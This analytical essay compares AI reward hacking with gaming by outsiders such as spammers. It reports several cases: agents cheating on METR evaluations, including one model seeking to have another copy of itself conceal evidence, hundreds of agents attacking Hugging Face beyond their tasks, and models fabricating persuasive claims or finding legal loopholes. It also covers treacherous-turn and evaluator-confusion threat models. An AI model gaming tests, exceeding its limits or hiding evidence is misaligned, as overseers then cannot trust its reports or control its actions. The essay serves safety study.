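When an agent passes a benchmark's tests with an empty program, the failure is causal, because the agent has raised its test result without doing the work. Belenky and colleagues call empty programs extremal because the agent has satisfied the check to an absurd degree, but an honest program gets the same passing score, so the score isn't extreme. Milder optimization wouldn't help, because if the benchmark accepted programs that passed 80% of the tests, an agent could build an empty program that passed 80%.

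The extremal label is defensible if the range refers to kinds of program instead of scores. Whoever wrote the tests had probably seen only honest attempts, and among those, passing was a good sign of quality. Gao and colleagues use the label this way for answers unlike the reward model's training data. The choice of label matters in practice because more varied examples can help fix a check that fails on unfamiliar programs, but an agent that can read the answers will pass however varied the tests are.

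Reading the answers also breaks the causal link between the proxy and the goal. Calling it adversarial adds that the agent's goal conflicted with the task writer's. That was equally true of the other categories in this dataset, because the same instruction gave every agent the conflicting goal. The agents were arguably obeying Bercovich and colleagues, who had asked for exploits.

Such a conflict may be hard to see from the outside. Bercovich and colleagues had a language model judge whether each run was an exploit. When they removed explicit mentions of hacking from the agents' comments, the judge caught 62% of exploits and wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. When they removed the comments altogether, leaving only the actions and their results, it caught 44%. Much of the evidence about an agent's aims therefore comes from what it writes down.

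More worryingly, a system may learn a general strategy from particular exploits. Wang and colleagues cite recent evidence that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can lead to deception and attempts to evade oversight on other tasks. They suggest that the system learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. A November 2025 paper from Anthropic, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which Bercovich and colleagues cite, connected such effects with a company's real training. "Emergent misalignment" means broadly harmful behaviour that nobody trained for. If this happens, training first rewards some exploits, and the trained agent then looks for others on its own.

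### Three scores for one model

Agents also cheat on tests of their ability. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. On one task it obtained hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depends heavily on what METR does with such runs:

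| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those four tasks and 70% if cheating counts as success. Dropping them also makes the result less certain, because only six tasks remain. In METR's case, dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

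METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model could do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. The cheating rate also doesn't depend only on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

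METR found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Detected cheating is a proxy for actual cheating, so training a model to reduce it will favour both honest runs and runs in which nobody notices the cheating. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

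METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

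Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so an honest attempt could not succeed. METR also describes how agents justified joining the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. About 700 agents took part, so this wasn't a single agent failing, but they were all OpenAI's own systems and no outside party had directed them to attack.

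METR's interpretation has limits. Its investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Still, METR had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which is far more direct evidence of motive than a platform usually has about a spammer.

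### When is an agent an adversary?

An agent counts as an adversary only if its goal differs from the principal's. A spammer's goal is usually obvious, but observers have to infer an AI agent's goal from its behaviour and its written reasoning. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat the four kinds of Goodhart failure in AI systems as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", and ask for evidence of the mechanism as well as the symptom.

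Belenky and colleagues use the label "adversarial" loosely when they apply it to a model that training has made too agreeable. They treat the training signal as the adversary, but a signal has no goal, and the developers chose this one. If a failure counts as adversarial whenever optimization finds a gap between proxy and goal, then Gao and colleagues' results would count too, although their language models had no information that a reward model existed.

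The label fits GPT-5.6 Sol better. Looking for hidden tests makes sense only as a way to raise a score, and concealing evidence suggests a conflict with whoever might find it. Training could still have produced some of this behavior as a habit. The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case, because the agents were gathering information about one specific scorer and knew they were exceeding their tasks. A habit learned in training could not have included that information, though training may well have taught them that scorers are worth investigating. An agent can therefore be both an adversary and a product of the training that rewarded it.

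Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting whether an exploit persists after the evaluator closes the loophole, and a version of that check could help distinguish the two optimizers. The evaluator would close the loophole, give the agent the same task without further training, and watch what it does. An agent with a fixed habit would repeat the old exploit and fail, while one that optimizes its score would look for a new exploit, as spammers do after Google updates its ranking. If the agent instead solved the task as intended, the old exploit was probably just the easiest route it had noticed. The evaluator would need to repeat this with several loopholes, because an agent may have learned more than one habit.

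## Does gaming by outsiders predict what a capable agent will do?

Outsiders game a metric when they have a goal that differs from the principal's, some knowledge of the metric, a cheap way to change it and something to gain from doing so. A casino operator who publishes pages on a medical site has all four. The operator wants gamblers, knows that Google ranks pages on established sites higher, pays little for each page and earns money from visitors. If any one of these were missing, the operator would probably leave the site alone.

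An AI agent doesn't start out with a business of this kind, so the record of outsiders gaming platforms can predict its behaviour only to the extent that training gives the agent something equivalent.

### What training supplies

The degree to which training gives an agent a conflicting goal can vary. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent whose behaviour depends partly on its score, with weight λ, and partly on the principal's real goal, with weight 1 − λ. Each quality of the work counts for λ times its weight in the score plus (1 − λ) times its true value. If the evaluation omits a quality, the first term is zero, and the quality counts for only (1 − λ) times its true value.

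Suppose a coding agent has ten hours to divide between passing tests and making the code easy to maintain, and the score measures only the tests. The developers value both equally, the score gives tests the same weight the developers do, and progress on each grows with the square root of the hours spent on it. The agent spends five hours on tests if λ is 0, about 5.5 if λ is 0.1, and eight if λ is 0.5.

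Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing what an agent does with and without evaluation. That comparison would miss a trained habit such as hard-coding answers, because the habit persists when nobody is scoring.

A spammer has to work out what a ranking rewards, but an agent doesn't need to know the metric for training to exploit it.

The ways an agent can game a system depend on what the agent can do. Wang and Huang argue that each new tool adds at least one way for work to be good or bad, and that each pair of tools that interact adds another. If all pairs interact, T tools give at least T + T(T − 1)/2 qualities to check, which is 15 for five tools and 1,275 for fifty. Developers who write three checks per tool would cover all 15 but only 12% of the 1,275.

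This arithmetic counts possible loopholes, and some of the unchecked qualities may hardly matter. Wang and Huang also treat a single overall score as covering only one quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. But a single score that weighed every quality correctly would leave nothing to exploit, so the number of separate scores doesn't determine whether there is a loophole.

Outsiders and agents differ most in their payoff. A spammer earns money for as long as the trick works, while an agent usually gets reward only during training. If a deployed agent games a score, it does so because of a habit or goal it acquired in training.

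### The same loopholes for everyone

The simplest argument that gaming by outsiders predicts what a capable agent will do is that a loophole exists before anyone finds it. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, reads earlier work on reward hacking as showing that the gap between score and quality is "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent", and more search widens that gap.

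Akhbari lists four exploits by the Automated Alignment Researcher, a system in which AI agents look for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. Each exploit depended on a missing protection. The last column adds the nearest equivalent on a platform.

| What the agents did | Missing protection | Platform equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the same method many times and reported the best result | A requirement to report repeated runs | Uploading near-copies until one gets lucky |
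| Submitted both possible answers and compared the scores | Feedback that doesn't reveal the answer | Watching which posts rise to learn what the ranking rewards |
| Ran the tests directly to get the answers | Isolation of the tests | None that most outsiders could use |
| Used patterns in the data, such as the most common answer in maths | Checks for shortcuts | Copying the surface traits of good pages |

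Gaming by outsiders closely resembles gaming by a capable agent in everything except how the tests are run. Outsiders normally can't open the program that ranks them, but an agent may have access to the computer that runs its evaluator.

Akhbari also cites a METR dataset of 103 cases in which advanced models bypassed or ignored a task's constraints without being prompted to. This shows that agents can misbehave without a hostile instruction, but a collection of cases can't show how often they do.

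### The treacherous turn

An agent that games its evaluation by behaving well is a harder case for the developer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI system does what people want while it is weak or in training, then acts on a different goal once it can do so without being stopped.

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes how adversarial Goodhart could occur in an AI system. The principal wants the system to do what people want forever, but the proxy is whether it does so during training, when it lacks the power to take over. A system with another goal can get a perfect proxy score and still pursue that goal later.

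A dishonest seller could do the same on a shopping site. The seller delivers a hundred $10 orders promptly, earns an excellent rating, takes payment for a hundred $500 orders and disappears. The rating was accurate for all the orders it covered, so checking it more carefully would not have helped.

The seller had this plan from the start, but an agent would have to acquire one. *Embedded Agency* argues that this can happen without any outsider, because a search through a large enough space of possible solutions will come across some that act as adversaries. Training an agent is a search through possible agents, some of which would behave well only until testing ended.

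The argument shows that training could produce such an agent, but not that it will, because an honest agent and one waiting to defect would get the same score. Which one training produces would depend on other things, such as which is easier to learn. A good training record is therefore weak evidence against a treacherous turn, but it isn't evidence for one.

### A threshold for attacking the evaluation

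Wang and Huang propose an economic version of the treacherous turn. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the evaluation stays fixed and the agent neglects whatever it doesn't measure. In the Campbell regime, the agent also spends effort on making the evaluation worse, by producing work that is harder to assess. (Manheim and Garrabrant use Campbell's name differently, for outsiders who exploit someone else's selection.)

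Their first conjecture is that an agent moves from one regime to the other at some level of capability. Honest work has diminishing returns, so an agent with few resources does best by working honestly, while one with many may gain more by confusing its evaluator.

In an invented example, an agent earns √h points for h hours of honest work. It can also spend four hours making its work so convoluted that the evaluator overlooks the flaws. This adds one point to its score without increasing the work's true value.

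| Hours available | Score if it only works | Score if it also confuses the evaluator | True value of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 2.41 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 2.73 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 3.83 | 2.83 |

The switch comes when the agent has 6.25 hours, though its goal stays the same. The true value drops by a full point and doesn't recover until the agent has 10.25 hours. Wang and Huang call such a range a capability trap, and their second conjecture is that real systems may have one.

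They don't claim to have proved either conjecture. They haven't shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with capability, so there might be several crossing points. They also assume that an evaluation never covers more as the agent becomes more capable, which they consider plausible but open to dispute. Developers could make this assumption false by using better models as evaluators. In the example, an evaluator that halved the bonus for convoluted work would move the switch from 6.25 hours to about 18.

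The model also assumes an agent that deliberately works to confuse its evaluator, so it can't show that training produces such an agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to have evidence concealed suggest that some systems already act against their evaluation. But the incidents are too few, and come from only one system, to tell whether there was a threshold.

### Why an agent may not behave like a spammer

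Developers have some control over an agent's goals, whereas platforms have none over what spammers want. Developers can also inspect an agent, test copies of it and retrain it. An agent that can do the task honestly may do so, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did in the *Terminal Wrench* runs even when told to cheat.

Thousands of outsiders also try different tricks, and others can copy whichever ones work. They compete, so a creator who avoids clickbait may lose viewers to one who doesn't. They also try again after each change to a ranking. A single agent on a single task, by contrast, has no rivals and may remember nothing afterwards.

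These differences are smaller during training, because repeatedly rewarding the best of many attempts recreates much of the outsiders' variety, competition and persistence. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a deployed agent than to its training. The difference in goals remains in both cases.

In the LessWrong post *The Goodhart Game*, John_Maxwell (2019) objects to the comparison with adversaries altogether. An attacker looks for an input that a model handles badly, whereas in a Goodhart failure the AI chooses an input to maximize something and may happen to pick one it handles badly. According to the post, the two have little in common except that models make mistakes, and perhaps that both processes lead to unfamiliar inputs.

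One of the post's examples shows how much an attacker gains by looking for mistakes. Suppose a model that sorts inputs into two classes is right 99% of the time, and an attacker has an independent model that is right 99.9% of the time. Among a million inputs, the first model alone will be wrong on about 9,990, and the attacker's model alone will be wrong on about 990. If the attacker picks an input on which the two disagree, the first model will be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

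An AI that maximizes a score runs into an error in that score only if the error makes a bad option look better than all the good ones. A record of successful attacks therefore includes many errors that such an AI would never reach. But the AI can use any loophole, while a spammer needs one that promotes the spammer's own page.

John_Maxwell also suspects that more options make Goodhart's law easier to overcome, since an AI can choose one that people have already labelled as good, or do nothing if it is unsure. *Embedded Agency* treats a large set of options as a source of danger. Both can be right, because John_Maxwell describes a search for an acceptable option, while *Embedded Agency* describes a search for the one with the highest score.

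The objection applies well to a program that picks from a fixed list, such as best-of-n sampling from a language model, but less well to agents that investigate their scorer, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did.

### Models that compete for customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, put language models in the outsider's position and trained them to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played the 20 characters in the audience, each of whom compared two messages and chose one.

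El and Zou then trained the writing model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The table shows results from a second version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers told the models to stay truthful throughout and had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims and other harms.

| Task | Model | Wins against its original version | False claims before | False claims after |
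|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

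This closely resembles gaming by an outsider. Customers use the pitch as a proxy for a good product, and a seller can improve the pitch without improving the product. The agent's motive came from training that rewarded winning and gave truthfulness no weight of its own, although nobody asked it to lie.

But wins and misrepresentation did not always rise together. Llama's social media posts won more often and contained fewer false claims. In sales, the simpler training method raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation from 0.9% to 1.4%, yet Qwen won only 50.1% of comparisons with its original version. Some of the increase may therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning, unrelated to what customers liked. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of customers' preferences.

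El and Zou's summary also makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs a gain measured in Llama with harms measured in Qwen.

Both models are small, with about 8 billion parameters each, and the audience was simulated. El and Zou did check one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated figure. This shows that the persuasion carried over to real readers, but not that the false claims persuaded them.

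### Models that look for gaps in regulations

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues tested whether models would find loopholes in laws and other rules. They built 72 simulated settings. For 32, they took real rules whose loopholes people had found and authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. Another 20 used invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those invented rules to fictional worlds.

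In each round, a language model reads the rules and the scoring guide and writes several strategies. A second model translates each strategy into actions from a hidden list and calculates the outcome. If a strategy exploits a loophole, the system adds a patch, a written rule against that strategy, to the next prompt. A strategy that violates a patch earns nothing. Other strategies earn more if they beat the previous best score or rank highly among the attempts in that round. Liu and colleagues never told the model to look for loopholes.

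In the settings based on real rules, the strategies matched 61.25% of the historical fixes on average, and 90.85% of the strategies matched at least one fix. The next table compares training with three methods that don't change the model, all with the same number of attempts.

| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
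| Many attempts at once, without patches | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and altering earlier strategies | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Training helped most with finding loopholes in real rules, but the model could already find over half of those without it. In the fictional worlds, making many attempts worked better than training. The model therefore had much of the ability before training, and the instruction to maximize a score was enough to bring it out. Liu and colleagues' models often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximize a score.

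Training on real rules seemed to teach a general skill. A model trained only on settings with real rules did over 15 percentage points better on the invented and fictional settings than models trained directly on those. That figure is for the best of several saved versions, so noise probably inflates it somewhat.

In one setting, a traveller earns one point for each dollar saved on a flight and fifty points for arriving. The model recommended hidden-city tickets, where the traveller books a longer journey because it costs less and gets off at the connection. It also advised taking only carry-on luggage and not linking frequent flyer accounts to such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten historical fixes.

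The advice about accounts would help a traveller avoid detection, so this looks like gaming in the full sense. But the scoring already rewarded the model for serving a traveller's interests, which conflict with the airline's, so the experiment can't show that training would create such a conflict in an agent that started with the principal's goal. The real loopholes are also public, and the model may have read about them.

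Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism and don't claim to measure real economic damage. A model judged whether strategies matched the fixes, though its verdicts agreed with people's final verdicts in 93 of 100 sampled cases. The result doesn't depend on one model, since four other open models matched 46% to 52% of the historical fixes. However, the researchers tested no closed frontier models.

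### Which proxies an agent can exploit

The record of outsiders gaming platforms is a good guide to what a capable agent will do. If outsiders can raise a metric without doing what the principal wants, a capable agent with the same access probably can too. The most direct evidence is that trained models rediscovered loopholes people had used, though this evidence is weaker the more the models were remembering those loopholes.

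The absence of gaming by outsiders is less informative. Outsiders may have left a proxy alone because they couldn't affect it or had nothing to gain, and an agent may have access to tests and logs that outsiders never saw.

Wang and Huang offer a way to look for weak points without any record of gaming. For each quality that the evaluation measures, they calculate

D = λ × (weight in the score / true weight) + (1 − λ)

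We should expect the agent to put too much effort into a quality if its D is above 1, and too little if its D is below 1. For example, if λ is 0.5 and a reward model gives agreeableness twice its true weight, D is 1.5, which predicts flattery. Comparing qualities by D assumes that they all respond to effort in the same way. Developers also have to estimate the true weights, and if they knew those well, they could have built a better score.

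### How soon it will happen

Gaming by outsiders is a poor guide to when a capable agent will start gaming a system. Outsiders bring their own intelligence, so they can game even a crude ranking formula as soon as they stand to gain from it. According to *Embedded Agency*, the Goodhart failures that come from a system's own optimization tend to appear in order as the system becomes more powerful, first regressional, then causal, then extremal and finally adversarial. This is a rough generalization, not backed by measurements, but it is a reason not to be reassured by a long period without adversarial behaviour from the system.

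A sufficiently capable model can also find exploits quickly. In Liu and colleagues' settings based on real rules, the first strategy the model found in training already matched 44% of the historical fixes on average. In a setting about drug patents, the model's early strategies led to patches resembling legal changes made in 2003 and 2013, in that order. Later patches resembled proposals that were still not law in 2026. The model covered in a short training run what had taken legislators and courts a decade, but it may have benefited from reading about their work.

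Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring by up to 20, which delayed the model's discovery of its first loophole but had little effect on how many it eventually found.

### Whether the agent intends it

We can infer almost nothing about an agent's intent from outsiders' behaviour. A site owner who buys links knows they are meant to raise the site's search ranking. The models in both experiments found exploits without being told to, and either the models or their training could have done the optimizing.

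When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It may not have recognized the rest as loopholes, which would be evidence against intent, or it may have recognized them without reporting them. The flagged loopholes don't settle whether the model intended to exploit them, since it may have recognized the problem only during the review.

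Evidence about an agent's intent has to come from that agent, for example from its written reasoning or from what it does when an evaluator closes the loophole. For the same reason, we can't use spam to estimate how likely a treacherous turn is. Spam shows that a party with a hidden goal can exploit a test, but not whether training will produce such a goal.

### Secrecy and frequent changes of metric

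Some defences against outsiders work less well against an agent. Keeping a metric secret makes spamming harder because spammers have to discover the metric before they can exploit it. Secrecy doesn't stop training from exploiting a reward, because the rewards reveal which behaviour scores well. After training, secrecy may still help against an agent that can't test its guesses. But an agent needs little access to test them, as shown by the agents that submitted both possible answers and compared the scores.

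Changing the metric often forces outsiders to spend effort adapting, and it can stop an agent whose behavior is fixed. It is less promising during training, because the agent can learn to adapt too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the rules changed after every successful exploit. When they extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, the model kept finding loopholes to the end. The highest scores usually came early, so the later loopholes generally gained it less. Many patches only banned the wording of a strategy, and the model then produced the same exploit in more compliant language. A patch that removed the underlying incentive might have worked better.

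Secrecy carries over best when it takes the form of a second measure that never affects training. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends optimizing one proxy and evaluating the result with another whose errors are independent. An agent can't learn during training to exploit a score that training never uses. The protection weakens if developers use the second measure to choose among trained models, because they are then optimizing for it too. It fails against an agent that behaves well on every test and waits until testing is over to misbehave.
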